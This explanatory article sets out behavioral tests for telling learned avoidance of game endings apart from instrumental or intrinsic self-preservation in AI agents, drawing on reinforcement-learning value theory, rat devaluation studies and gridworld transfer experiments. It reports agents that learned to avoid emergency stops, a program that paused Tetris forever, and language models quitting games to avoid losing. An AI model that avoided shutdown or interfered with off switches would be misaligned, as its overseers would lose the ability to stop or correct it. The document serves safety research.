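# Behavioral tests for telling self-preservation from learned avoidance in AI agents

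## Why avoiding the end of a game has several explanations

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward, a number its designers assign to events. Agents are often trained on games. An agent that has learned to play a game usually avoids whatever ends it, such as a pit, a ghost or a stack of blocks that reaches the top of the screen. This behavior is termination avoidance, whatever its cause.

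The cause matters for AI safety because an agent that avoids termination in general has a reason to interfere with an off switch it has never encountered, while an agent that avoids pits because training gave them a low score does not. The two behave alike until someone changes the conditions, and it is still unclear which explanation fits language models. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 experimental studies of models available by mid-2025. It graded self-preservation "weakly plausible", which rates the quality of the evidence rather than how likely self-preservation is. It found that the evidence could not yet distinguish avoidance that serves a goal from simpler patterns triggered by the test scenarios. These explanations are easier to separate in game-playing agents, because the experimenter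 usually wrote the reward and can change it.

### States, rewards and values

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (2018), sets out the usual vocabulary. At each time step, the agent receives a state, which is a description of its situation such as the layout of a board, and picks an action. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, then returns a new state and a reward. A policy is the rule, learned or given, that the agent uses to pick its actions. An episode is one run of the task. It ends in a terminal state, after which the agent takes no more actions and receives no more reward.

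Reward expresses the goal. For chess the natural choice is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. The agent tries to maximize its total future reward, and most formulations count later rewards for less. The discount factor, written γ, is the number between 0 and 1 by which each step of delay multiplies a reward. The total from a given moment on is then

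reward₁ + γ · reward₂ + γ² · reward₃ + …

and the value of a state is the total that the agent can expect from there under its policy.

Suppose an agent walks on a platform with a pit at one end. Each step that keeps it on the platform gives a reward of 1, and a step into the pit gives 0 and ends the episode. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an agent that stays on the platform forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The pit is a terminal state and has value 0, because no reward follows it. At the edge, stepping back is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and stepping forward is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so an agent that only compares these two values steps back. Low values also spread backward from the pit. If a patch of ice sends the agent sliding into the pit after three more rewarded steps, the ice is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, so the agent learns to avoid the ice too.

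This agent received no penalty for falling. It avoids the end of the episode, worth 0, only because continuing is worth 10, and a different reward can reverse that preference. Designers of maze tasks often give a reward of −1 for every step before the exit, so wandering forever is worth −10, ending the episode is worth 0, and the agent does best to leave quickly. Adding 2 to every reward in that maze makes each step worth +1, and the agent then does best never to leave. In a task that has no end, adding a constant c to every reward would not change the agent's choices, because it raises every value by the same amount, c/(1 − γ).

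An agent's behavior also does not reveal which reward it was trained on. In a standard exercise, a cart must keep a hinged pole upright. A designer can give a reward of +1 for each step the pole stays up, or a reward of −1 when it falls and 0 otherwise. Both schemes favor balancing for as long as possible. But with a discount factor γ of 0.9, continued balancing is worth 10 under the +1 scheme, while under the −1 scheme an agent whose episode ends with the fall loses only 1 by letting the pole drop. Two agents may therefore balance equally well but stand to lose very different amounts from a fall, and a recording of successful balancing would not show this difference.

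Termination alone can teach an agent avoidance. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) studied agents whose supervisor could intervene only with an emergency stop that ended the run. In a lunar landing task, the supervisor stopped the craft when it came down too fast near the ground. A craft trained only to avoid these stops kept away from the ground, so it was never stopped but also never landed. In an appendix, they report that avoidance appeared even when every reward was zero and a stop did nothing except end the run. A plausible reason is that the family of training methods they used adds a small bonus at each step for keeping actions varied, and a stop ends that bonus.

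### The program that paused Tetris

The best-known example of a program avoiding the end of a game involves no training of this kind. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s home console. The program is real, although the paper appeared at a joke conference.

The console has 2,048 bytes of general working memory, and the program measures its progress using only those bytes. Tom Murphy first recorded himself briefly playing a game. The program then searched the recording for ordered lists of bytes whose values tended to go up. It compared the values in dictionary order. For example, the world number counts first and the level number only breaks ties, so passing from level 1-4 to level 2-1 counts as a rise. Each list became an objective function, weighted according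 to how far its values had risen between the start and end of the recording.

The program chooses its moves using an emulator, a software copy of the console that can save its state, run ahead and return to the saved state. It keeps 40 candidate futures, which are sequences of button presses initially built from snippets of Murphy's own inputs. Each lasts 50 to 800 frames, or roughly one to thirteen seconds of play. In each round, the program tries the first ten frames of every future as its next move, runs all 40 futures from the resulting position, and compares the memory at the end of each with the memory before the move. It then commits to the ten frames that lead to the largest increases in memory values, replaces the worst futures, and starts again.

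In Tetris the player stacks falling pieces and clears full rows, and the game ends when the next piece has no room. Murphy's program played badly, piling up pieces as fast as it could and clearing no rows. Placing a piece earns a few points, which the program probably counted as progress. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, the program pressed Start to pause it and left it paused.

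The search can produce this pause without any rule about losing. Near the top of the screen, every future in which the piece kept falling reached the end of the game within its few seconds, and the bytes that had been rising presumably stopped or reset. In a future that included pressing Start, those bytes kept their values and may even have risen slightly. Murphy points out, for a different game, that memory tracking the music keeps advancing during a pause, so paused states probably look like modest progress. His plot of the Tetris objective functions also shows what appear to be frame counters, which climb smoothly through the whole recording. After the pause, pressing Start again led back to the falling piece, so waiting scored better in each new round too.

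Pausing was an option by accident, because Murphy had pressed Start to get through the menus while recording, which put the button among the snippets. It is also the only lasting way to avoid losing at Tetris. *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (2019) cites a proof that every game ends with probability 1, even with perfect play, because some sequences of pieces defeat any placement.

Murphy also ran the program on other games. He kept the search settings he had tuned on Super Mario Bros., but the program learned new objective functions and snippets from a new recording each time, so these runs compare separately prepared programs rather than testing one program under new conditions. The program avoided dying in some cases and not in others. On its last life in Bubble Bobble, it paused for about a thousand frames until it found a promising future, then resumed and killed three monsters.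 Earlier in the same game it had sacrificed lives, apparently because dying was a fast way to reach the corner where the character restarts. Mario jumped into an easy pit at the start of level 1-3. Murphy explains that the objective did not include the number of lives and that the setback was small. In Pac-Man, the program had no future that brought the character near the remaining 13 dots, and it ran into the ghosts.

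These deaths don't fit well with a general aversion to being ended, but they are weak evidence against it. Mario's jump lost a life but didn't end the game. Pac-Man's program may have been unable to pause because its input snippets didn't include pressing Start.

The Tetris pause fits almost any explanation. The program may have paused because the memory states that follow a lost game score low, because pausing protected points already won, or because it favored counters that climb as long as the machine runs. It faced one kind of ending and had one way to avoid it, pausing, which carried no penalty. Murphy reports no run in which losing earned points, falling bytes counted as progress, or the game could end in a way that the simulated futures did not include.

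Losing and ending were also the same event in Tetris, but other games can end without a loss. In *Winning at All Cost* (2025), language models playing tic-tac-toe were told not to lose, and they frequently quit rather than make a move that might lose the game. A program that keeps a Tetris game from ending could also be avoiding a loss, and the same tendency would make it quit a game where quitting avoids one.

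### Three explanations

*Learned avoidance* is termination avoidance that consists only of low values or habits attached to particular states and actions met in training. It follows from how agents commonly learn values, which can be by averaging the rewards that followed each state they visited. The averages approach the true values with more visits, but this method gives no estimate for an ending the agent never came near. If a neural network stores the values, a state that looks like a pit from training may take on some of that pit's low value. Learned avoidance can therefore extend to a second pit of the same color without being a more general avoidance of termination.

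*Instrumental self-preservation* is avoiding termination because the agent represents it as cutting off something else the agent pursues. This requires some model in which a certain event ends the episode and stops the reward. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out an argument by Turner and colleagues for expecting such avoidance from optimal agents. In their example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Shutdown leads only to itself, so it leaves the agent the fewest options, and only a very particular reward function makes it the best choice. The theorem behind this argument describes policies that are already optimal, so experiments are needed to find out whether a given trained agent represents termination as cutting anything off.

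*Intrinsic self-preservation* is giving weight to continuing as such, beyond the reward that continuing brings. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, writes the contrast as two sums. A purely intrinsic agent maximizes the discounted total of an indicator that is 1 on every step on which the agent is alive. A purely instrumental agent maximizes the discounted total of reward:

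intrinsic: maximize the expected sum of γᵗ · aliveₜ

instrumental: maximize the expected sum of γᵗ · rewardₜ

On the platform with the pit, the two formulas give the same sum because the reward is 1 for each step alive. Agents built on either formula would have the same best policy, so watching them play for hours would not tell them apart. Altman treats this kind of equivalence as a reason to look inside the agent. To tell the agents apart by behavior, a test has to change the task until the sums differ.

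An agent may also combine the two. One can model it as receiving the ordinary reward plus a private bonus b for every step it continues. If b = 0, the agent values continuing only as a means to the ordinary reward. A larger b gives more weight to continuing for its own sake.

Such a bonus can arise without anyone intending it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes how this can happen. Many systems learn their reward function from human choices, and people choose things partly for what they lead to, so the learned function can mistakenly reward the means itself. In the paper's example, an agent must pass through an intermediate state, where the true reward is −1, to reach a large prize M, and then faces a long wait for the next chance. Suppose the wait averages 100 steps and the learned reward for the intermediate state is mistakenly M/20.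 A full round then yields only about M/100 of learned reward per step, while staying in the intermediate state yields M/20 per step, so the agent does better by the learned reward if it stays there forever.

Marklund and colleagues extend the reasoning to self-preservation. They argue that if a system learns to attribute reward to survival, when survival was only useful for something else, it has acquired an intrinsic motive from an instrumental one. Their proofs cover only the three-state example, so the extension to survival is an argument by analogy, but it gives a reason not to dismiss the intrinsic explanation.

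Instrumental and intrinsic self-preservation together make up general self-preservation, as opposed to learned avoidance.

### What each explanation predicts

A transfer test puts a trained agent in conditions that differ from training in a chosen respect, before any further training. Retraining would defeat the purpose because, given enough new episodes, even an agent that relies only on stored values will learn to avoid a new hazard or head for a rewarded exit, and its behavior will again fit every explanation. Psychologists used the same logic when they changed how much rats valued a food and then watched whether the rats still worked for it.

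Three changes are of particular interest: introducing a shutdown mechanism that was absent from training, rewarding the agent for stopping, and reversing the sign of a reward.

| Explanation | New shutdown mechanism | Payment to stop | Reversed reward sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned avoidance | Ignores it | Does not respond; goes on avoiding familiar endings | Does not respond; goes on avoiding familiar endings |
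| Instrumental self-preservation | Avoids it once its effect is known | Accepts a high enough payment | Seeks termination |
| Intrinsic self-preservation | Avoids it once its effect is known | Asks a higher price | May go on avoiding termination at a loss |

Suppose a switch on the platform ends the episode, and the agent is told what the switch does. An agent driven by learned avoidance has no low value stored for the switch, so it walks over that spot as it would any other. An agent with either form of general self-preservation keeps away from the switch, so its behavior doesn't show which form it has.

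The next test is to offer the agent a one-time reward for stepping into the pit. The indifference price is the reward at which an agent is as likely to accept termination as to refuse it. For the purely instrumental agent, it is 10, the value of what the agent gives up. For the intrinsic agent, which gets a bonus of b = 0.5 per step, it is 1.5/(1 − 0.9) = 15. The instrumental agent therefore accepts an offer of 12, while the intrinsic agent and the agent with learned avoidance both refuse it. If the offer rises to 20, the instrumental and intrinsic agents both accept.

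Testing a range of offers can distinguish an agent that never accepts from one that switches at 10 and one that switches at 15, but the results do not always show why the agents differ. An agent with a large enough bonus refuses every offer the experimenter thinks to make, just as an agent with learned avoidance does. An instrumental agent that overestimates the value of continuing by half also switches at 15. The switching point is therefore informative only alongside an independent measure of what the agent expects to earn by continuing.

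If we reverse the sign, so that each step on the platform gives a reward of −1, continuing forever is worth −10 and the pit is worth 0, so the instrumental agent heads for the pit. The agent with learned avoidance still avoids the edge because of its stored values. The intrinsic agent's choice depends on the size of its bonus. At b = 0.5, each further step is worth −0.5 and continuing forever is worth −5, so it jumps too. It stays on the platform only if the bonus is above 1, which is why the table has "may". Reversing the sign therefore exposes instrumental self-preservation, but it does not distinguish learned avoidance from a strong intrinsic motive, or a weak intrinsic motive from none.

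No single column of the table separates all three explanations, but two columns together can. An agent that avoids the new switch and seeks termination after the reversal behaves as instrumental self-preservation predicts. An agent that avoids the switch and still avoids termination after the reversal shows a strong intrinsic motive. An agent that ignores the switch but keeps avoiding the pit fits learned avoidance. To identify a weak intrinsic motive, the experimenter must also measure how much reward the agent will give up to avoid termination.

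All of this assumes that the agent can detect the change without further training. A network whose only input is the screen cannot detect that the reward's sign has flipped. It will act as before, and the experimenter will learn little about how it would act if it could detect the change. The assumption is easier to meet with an agent that plans using an explicit reward function, which the experimenter can edit, or with one that follows written instructions. Murphy's program is a planner of this kind, so an experimenter could make decreasing byte values count as progress, change nothing else, and see whether the program still pauses.

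### Termination and the endless room

Payment and reversal tests cannot easily distinguish a weak intrinsic motive from an instrumental one, because both tests require the experimenter to know how much the agent values continuing. A comparison that follows from the definition of value does not require this knowledge.

To handle tasks with and without an end in one notation, *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats the end of an episode as entry into a special state that leads only to itself and pays zero forever. An endless room without reward fits that description. Let V be the value of such a room. One step in it pays 0 and leads back to the same room, so

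V = 0 + γV, hence (1 − γ)V = 0, hence V = 0

for any discount factor below 1. A terminal state also has value 0. Suppose the agent stands between two doors, one that ends the episode and one that opens onto the endless room, and that passing through either door pays the same amount r. Each choice is then worth r + γ × 0 = r. To a pure value-maximizer the doors are equal, and it has no basis for favoring one of them.

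An agent that avoids termination more than it avoids the room is therefore responding to something besides value. Intrinsic self-preservation could explain this. In Altman's pure form, the agent counts 1 for every step alive, so the room is worth 10 to it and termination 0. With the smaller bonus of b = 0.5, the room is still worth 5. The instrumental agent avoids both doors equally, because it gets nothing from either and both cut off whatever it was pursuing. The comparison works whether the reward outside the room is positive or negative, and the experimenter does not have to estimate how much the agent expected to earn there.

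A careless experiment can produce a preference between two outcomes of equal value for reasons other than self-preservation. One is the agent's history. If it fell into hundreds of pits in training and never saw the room, its preference for the room may be only learned avoidance of pits. Equal practice with both doors helps, but the agent may still overestimate the room's value. Learning software normally fixes the value of a terminal state, such as the pit, at exactly 0, while the agent has to learn that the room is also worth 0. A common kind of update moves the room's estimated value, V, a tenth of the way toward 0.9V, which shrinks it by 1 percent. An estimate that starts at 5 therefore needs about 460 updates to fall to 0.05. An agent tested before then would pick the room because its estimate was still too high.

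The bonus for varied actions can also lead an agent to avoid termination. An agent trained the way Pronovost and colleagues trained theirs would receive a small bonus for every step in the endless room, as long as the room allowed more than one action, and none after termination. It would therefore prefer the room even if it had no stake in its own continuation. If the room allows only one action, the bonus no longer differs between staying there and terminating.

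The zero also has to be exact. An unintended reward of 0.01 per step would make the room worth 0.1. Designers often add a per-step penalty to discourage delay, and a penalty of 0.01 would make the room worth −0.1 and push the agent toward termination.

If the agent avoids both doors equally after such precautions, it is unlikely to have an intrinsic motive large enough to matter. Learned avoidance and instrumental self-preservation both remain possible, because an agent that has practiced with both doors would have stored the same low value for each. Telling these two explanations apart requires an ending that the agent has never practiced.

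## Revaluation experiments in animals: changing an outcome's worth without retraining

A rat may press a lever for food because it expects the food and wants it, or because pressing has become an automatic response to the sight of the lever. The same ambiguity arises when an agent stays away from a pit. Psychologists call behavior goal-directed if it depends on the current worth of its outcome, and a habit if it does not. Counting presses during training cannot distinguish the two, so experimenters lower the worth of the food and test whether the rat presses less, a method called outcome devaluation.

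### Spoiling the food away from the lever

A hungry rat first learns that pressing a lever delivers food pellets. The experimenter then removes the lever, lets the rat eat some pellets, and makes it ill with an injection of lithium chloride, so that it comes to dislike them. Finally, the experimenter returns the lever and counts presses without delivering any food. If the rat represents pressing as a way to get pellets, it should press less. If pressing is a habit, the rat should press as much as before, because nothing has happened at the lever to weaken the habit.

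A rat that has been ill might also press less for other reasons, such as a general loss of appetite. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, controlled for this by giving every rat two foods, one that it earned by pressing and one that arrived regardless of what it did. They then gave the experimental group an aversion to the earned food and the control group an aversion to the free food. In one experiment the rats received the two foods on separate days, and in another the foods alternated within each session. In both experiments, rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls when no food was available. Later relearning tests showed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The simplest explanation is that the rats remembered which food pressing had produced.

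Between training and test, the rats learned that a certain food makes them ill, but they had no chance to learn anything new about pressing. In these experiments, "without retraining" therefore means without retraining the behavior under test.

Letting an animal eat its fill of a food also lowers that food's worth to it, but only temporarily. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice drank their fill of one flavor of liquid food for 45 minutes before a test without rewards. They drank the flavor they had earned by pressing on one day and a different flavor on another, so each mouse served as its own control. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the earned flavor.

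### Why the test withholds the outcome

If pellets kept arriving during the test, even a rat driven by habit would soon press less, because each press would now bring something it disliked. The test would then measure how fast the rat learns from the new consequence.

*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* shows why testing without food matters. After the experimenters made the food aversive, one group of rats previously given amphetamine kept pressing in the test without food, even though the devaluation had worked. Across the groups with devalued food, visits to the food tray fell to 39 percent of their earlier rate, compared with 109 percent in rats whose food had not been devalued. When pressing delivered pellets again, the rats with devalued food pressed less than the others regardless of their drug history, so a test with food alone would have missed the habit.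 *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* describes a session that includes both tests, with five minutes of unrewarded pressing followed by 25 minutes of rewarded pressing.

The drawback of withholding the food is that the rats also learn that the lever has stopped working, so the first minutes of the test are the most informative.

### Longer training can produce habits

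The same behavior can pass this test early in training and fail it later. *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that behavior is at first largely goal-directed and becomes more habitual with practice. Extensively trained animals often keep performing an action after the experimenter has spoiled its reward.

The pattern is less dependable in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce habits experimentally. The pattern also does not carry over directly to artificial agents. An agent that only stores values acts habitually from its first update, so stopping its training early would not make it goal-directed. In agents that combine planning with stored values, though, the balance between the two could shift with training, so the amount of training is worth varying.

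### Devaluing avoidance in rats

Avoidance is harder to devalue than feeding because, when avoidance succeeds, the only result is that no shock comes. An experimenter can make the shock less unpleasant or spoil whatever the animal gets by avoiding it. For an agent that avoids termination, the equivalents are making termination attractive and making continuation unattractive.

In *Devaluation of response-produced safety signals reveals circuits for goal-directed versus habitual avoidance*, Sears, Andrade and colleagues (2024) devalued a safety signal that rats produced by avoiding a shock. The rats completed 30 trials a day in a two-compartment box. In each trial, a warning noise sounded for up to 15 seconds, and a shock followed unless the rat crossed to the other side. Crossing stopped the noise, cancelled the shock and turned on a five-second tone, which came to signal safety. Training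 lasted 5 days for some rats and 20 for others. The researchers excluded rats that were not avoiding at least 70 percent of shocks by the fifth session.

In a different chamber, the devalued group then received 40 tones that each ended with a shock, while a comparison group received tones and shocks at separate times. For the test, all rats returned to the original box and heard the warning noise 15 times. Crossing had no effect on the noise, and neither the tone nor any shock occurred.

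Among males with 5 days of training, the devalued group crossed much less than the comparison group. The tone was absent from the test, so these rats must have relied on their memory of what crossing used to produce. Fear of the tone could also have disrupted their behavior in general, so Sears and colleagues included a group trained to avoid with a period of darkness as the safety signal instead. Pairing the tone with shock did not reduce this group's avoidance. Males with 20 days of training feared the tone after the pairings but kept crossing as before, which is consistent with a habit.

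Females kept crossing after either amount of training, but the test could not show whether their avoidance was habitual or goal-directed, because the tone had largely kept its worth in the box where they were tested. Sears and colleagues found this by measuring how much the tone frightened them in different places. After 20 days of training, devalued females froze for 53 percent of the tone in the chamber where it had been paired with shocks, but for only 5 percent in the avoidance test box. Pairing the tone with shocks in the original box did not settle the question, since the groups still did not differ.

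Another experiment weakened the connection between the avoidance response and the safety signal without changing the signal's value. Rats that received extra periods of signaled safety regardless of what they did made about half as many avoidance responses as before, and this time females also responded less than their controls. After moderate training, avoidance in both sexes therefore seems to depend on its consequences.

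An earlier experiment supported the opposite conclusion. In *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance*, Fernando, Urcelay and colleagues (2014) trained rats to press a lever that postponed shocks and produced a five-second sound. They then raised the sound's worth for some rats by playing it to them under morphine. Other rats received the drug and the sound in separate sessions. For the first ten minutes of a drug-free test, pressing produced no sound, and the two groups pressed at similar rates. Once pressing produced the sound again, the rats that had heard it under morphine pressed more. Fernando and colleagues conclude that the sound had strengthened a habit of pressing, and that the rats were not pressing in order to hear it.

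The reported statistics imply that the last experiment used only eleven rats, so the lack of a difference in the first ten minutes is weak evidence. The procedures also differed in that one raised the worth of a safety signal while the other lowered it, and only Sears and colleagues warned their rats before each shock. Both results are compatible with avoidance being either goal-directed or habitual, depending on how the animal learned it.

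Experimenters have also devalued the shock itself. Fernando and colleagues earlier changed its worth by delivering it under morphine or amphetamine with no lever present. Sears and colleagues object that no such study shows avoidance dropping from the start of the test, and that most did not vary the amount of training. They add that a milder shock also makes safety from it less valuable, so the experimenter cannot tell which change the animal is responding to.

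### Telling people that the shock is off

In human studies, an experimenter can devalue a shock by telling participants that it will not come. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* describes a task in which participants learned to press with the left or right foot to avoid a shock to the matching wrist. The experimenter then disconnected the electrode on one wrist. Someone acting to avoid shocks should ignore the warning for the disconnected wrist and keep responding to the warning for the other.

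In the version that *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* used, the experimenters told participants about the disconnected wrist and then delivered no shocks during the test. Participants did not know that the shocks had stopped, so they still had a reason to respond to the other warning. The test had only nine trials, three for each signal, which left them little time to find out.

*Mapping affective pathways to compulsion* applied devaluation to the avoidance of unpleasant sounds, a scream and a scratching noise, in 443 people. Of these, 237 (53 percent) stopped responding to the devalued signal completely. Across the whole sample, people responded to it far less than to the signal that still mattered, but slightly more than to a signal that had never led to a sound. Most of their avoidance therefore followed the outcome's current worth, and the rest looks like habit. Carelessness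 is a less likely explanation for the rest, because it should have produced just as many responses to the signal that had never led to a sound.

### A changed reward and a changed route

All the devaluations so far changed what an outcome was worth, which researchers call reward revaluation. In transition revaluation, the experimenter instead changes which outcome an action leads to. An agent may adapt to one kind of change but not the other.

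Two experiments compared them in people. In one, 58 participants played 20 short games. Each game showed two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward. Once participants had learned which sequence had the larger reward, a second phase showed the sequences only from the middle picture onward. In some games, the rewards at the two ends had changed places. In others, the links had changed, so each middle picture led to the other sequence's ending. Either way, the starting picture that had been better was now worse. Participants then rated the two starting pictures, which they had not seen since the change. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* explains that this gap makes the task a test of more than stored values.

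People adjusted their ratings after both changes, but more after the swapped rewards than after the swapped links (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). Their ratings still changed far more after swapped links than in games where nothing changed (t(57) = 9.05, p < 0.001). In the other experiment, participants chose their own path through the rooms of a castle and made one test choice after each change. Their odds of switching to the newly better path were about 2.2 times as high after a change in reward as after a change in the available routes.

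A planner that learned new rewards faster than new links would show the same asymmetry, and *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner as a rival explanation. One condition in the castle experiment bears on this, because it changed only rewards, but in a way that altered which door was best in a later room. People switched about as often as they did after the routes changed, which suggests that they had trouble working out where a path would now lead.

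A method called the successor representation predicts this pattern. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, place it between two better-known designs. A model-free agent stores only the value of each action. A model-based agent stores which states follow which and what each one pays, and it computes values when it has to choose. An agent with a successor representation stores how often it expects to visit each state in the future, counting later visits for less. *Reward Bases* writes the relation between the three as

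V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = Mr

where r lists the reward of every state, T holds the probabilities of moving between states under the current policy, and M is the stored table of expected visits. If r changes, the agent multiplies the same M by the new r and has new values at once. If T changes, M is out of date, and the agent has to learn it again from experience.

In the example of the platform with the pit, an agent at the edge expects 10 discounted steps on the platform if it steps back and none if it steps forward. If the reward becomes −1, the same counts give values of −10 and 0, and the agent jumps. But several steps from the edge, the stored counts are still based on the agent turning back when it gets there. Walking toward the edge and walking away both get a value of −10, so the agent has no reason to approach the pit.

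Suppose the reward is positive again and a switch that ends the episode replaces one patch of floor. The agent learns this by starting a few episodes on the switch, just as people in the picture games saw the changed links only from the middle onward. The count for standing on the switch falls to zero, but the count for stepping onto it from the next patch stays at 10.

| What the agent stores | Reward reversed, agent at the edge | Reward reversed, agent far from the edge | Switch ends the episode, reward positive |
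|---|---|---|---|
| Values of actions | Steps back | No reason to approach the pit | Walks onto the switch |
| Expected visits | Jumps | No reason to approach the pit | Walks onto the switch |
| A full model | Jumps | Walks to the edge and jumps | Avoids the switch |

An agent with a successor representation would therefore seek termination after a reversal, as instrumental self-preservation predicts, but still walk onto a new off switch, as learned avoidance predicts. A reversal test alone is thus poor evidence of how an agent would treat a shutdown mechanism it had not practiced with. The result also depends on the starting position, since the same agent jumps off the platform when it starts at the edge but does nothing unusual when it starts in the middle.

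### Informing an artificial agent without retraining it

A rat can find out that pellets make it ill, and a person can be told that an electrode is off, but a network that sees only the screen has no comparable way to find out about a change in reward. Reward affects the network only in training, when the learning algorithm uses it to adjust the network's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. Restarting training at the pit would be like giving the rat spoiled pellets for pressing. A fair test needs an agent that can find out about the change while its weights stay fixed.

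An outcome's value is easiest to change in a planner with a replaceable reward function. But if the planner computes its choices exactly, it will seek termination whenever the edited reward makes termination the best option. That result follows from the program and doesn't show anything the planner learned in training. The test is more informative when parts of the planner are learned, such as its model of which events end an episode.

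A planner's learned values can also mislead an experimenter. Carvalho and colleagues note that planners often look ahead only a limited distance and use learned values to guide the search. Suppose the agent on the platform looks three steps ahead and then adds a stored value of 10 from its training. After the reward becomes −1, the agent values staying at −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 10 = 4.58, so it still avoids the pit, which is worth 0. It would need to look at least seven steps ahead to rate jumping higher. An experimenter who replaced the reward function but forgot the stored values could mistake this avoidance for an intrinsic motive to continue.

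*An agent that receives the reward rule as input* can be a network trained on many rules, with the current one supplied alongside the screen. Carvalho and colleagues describe a related design, successor features, in which the agent predicts how much of each feature it will encounter and multiplies these amounts by weights that define the task. Here the experimenter can change the reward for each step from 1 to −1 without any training. Interpreting the result requires knowing which rules the agent practiced. If it often trained with penalized steps beside a pit, jumping is a practiced response. If it never received a negative number as part of the rule, its failure to jump may only mean the network handles unfamiliar numbers badly. A better test would train the agent with penalized steps in some rooms and pits in others, then combine them for the first time.

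*An agent that learns within an episode* adjusts its behavior using a memory of recent events. It has to experience the change in reward, so a careless test would again measure learning speed. To avoid this, the experimenter can let the agent discover the new reward in a room without a pit, then move it to the edge of the pit and withhold all further reward, as with the rat and the lever. (A network with no memory does not need this precaution, because reward during the test cannot affect it.) Such a test can show whether the agent applies what it has just learned about reward to a choice about termination, but it cannot easily show what the agent would learn from termination itself. If its memory is erased at the end of each episode, the agent retains nothing from earlier endings.

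*A language model told about the change in words* resembles the people with the disconnected electrode. This design is the most flexible, because the experimenter can describe a new payoff or shutdown mechanism in a sentence, but its results are the hardest to interpret. The wording may suggest which answer the experimenter wants. The model's training text also contains many stories about machines and off switches, so a form of termination that is new to the task may be familiar from training. A model that keeps avoiding termination may have misunderstood the sentence or treated it as untrue.

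For any of these agents, the experimenter has to check that the agent has registered the new reward. In rats, the relearning test and the measurements of freezing did this. For an agent on the platform, the experimenter can offer a choice between a short and a long path to the same place, where neither path ends the episode. Once each step gives a reward of -1, an agent that has registered the change should prefer the short path. The result for female rats is a reason to run this check in the same environment as the main test, since a change that registers in one place may have no effect in another. If the agent takes the short path and still refuses the pit from the edge, ignorance of the new reward is no longer a good explanation for the refusal.

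## Moved hazards and new layouts in gridworlds and platform games

The most direct test for general self-preservation would expose a trained agent to a way of being shut down that it had never encountered. In most experiments on game-playing agents, researchers have instead moved a familiar hazard or built new levels from familiar parts. These experiments show whether an agent's avoidance depends on particular places, but not whether it would extend to an unfamiliar kind of shutdown.

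### Lava that moves by one cell

A gridworld is a board of square cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents a set of gridworlds, each built around one safety problem. Two of them, the lava world and the off-switch world, concern hazards or interruptions. In both, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 points for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. Episodes last at most 100 steps.

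In the lava world, the agent has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. The layout never changes during training, but at test the bridge is randomly moved one cell up or down. The lava looks the same and touching it still ends the episode. The agent does no further learning, so this is a transfer test.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents for a million steps each. Rainbow learns a value for every action, while A2C adjusts its policy directly based on the rewards that follow. In the test layouts, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C −78.5. Any run that reaches the goal scores at least −50, so both agents usually failed. In some runs the agent went straight into the lava, and in others it pushed against the same wall for the whole episode. The averages don't show how often each happened, and an agent that stays at a wall scores −100 without touching lava.

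The networks' design helps explain this behavior. They received the board as a grid of numbers, one per cell, and had no built-in way to treat lava in one cell like lava in another. Because the lava never moved in training, a network could learn the route without using those numbers at all. At test, some cells held numbers they had never held in training, which can disturb a network's output unpredictably. The agents had probably learned a sequence of moves rather than a response to lava. Their failure is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would act if it recognized the hazard.

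### Deaths on unseen levels

Training on many layouts forces an agent to look at where the hazards are. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained agents on a limited number of five-by-five boards, each with one lava cell and one goal. Only the arrangement varied between boards. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for touching the lava, and 0 for running out of time after 50 steps. Each agent then had one try at boards it had not seen, without further learning.

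In gridworld tests that counted deaths separately from other failures, a standard agent that learns action values still walked into lava on some unseen boards after training on 1,000 others. Averaging the estimates of nine separately trained networks reduced these deaths. So did adding a network that learned from the same experience to recognize and block fatal moves. On one board, one of the nine networks rated stepping into the lava as the best move, but the average of all nine did not. The training experience evidently held enough information to prevent many of these deaths, but a single network did not apply it reliably to new boards.

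Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much variety an agent needs in training. They built CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels. The character starts at the far left and a coin lies at the far right, with stationary and moving obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle kills the character and ends the level. The coin is the only reward, so dying carries no penalty beyond losing the chance to collect it.

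The researchers trained each agent for 256 million steps on a fixed set of levels, then tested it on new levels without adjusting it. The table shows the share of levels in which the agent collected the coin, for the larger of the two main network designs they compared.

| Levels in training | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 99% | 80% |
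| 1,000 | 98% | 85% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 91% |
| 4,000 | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 98% | 98% |

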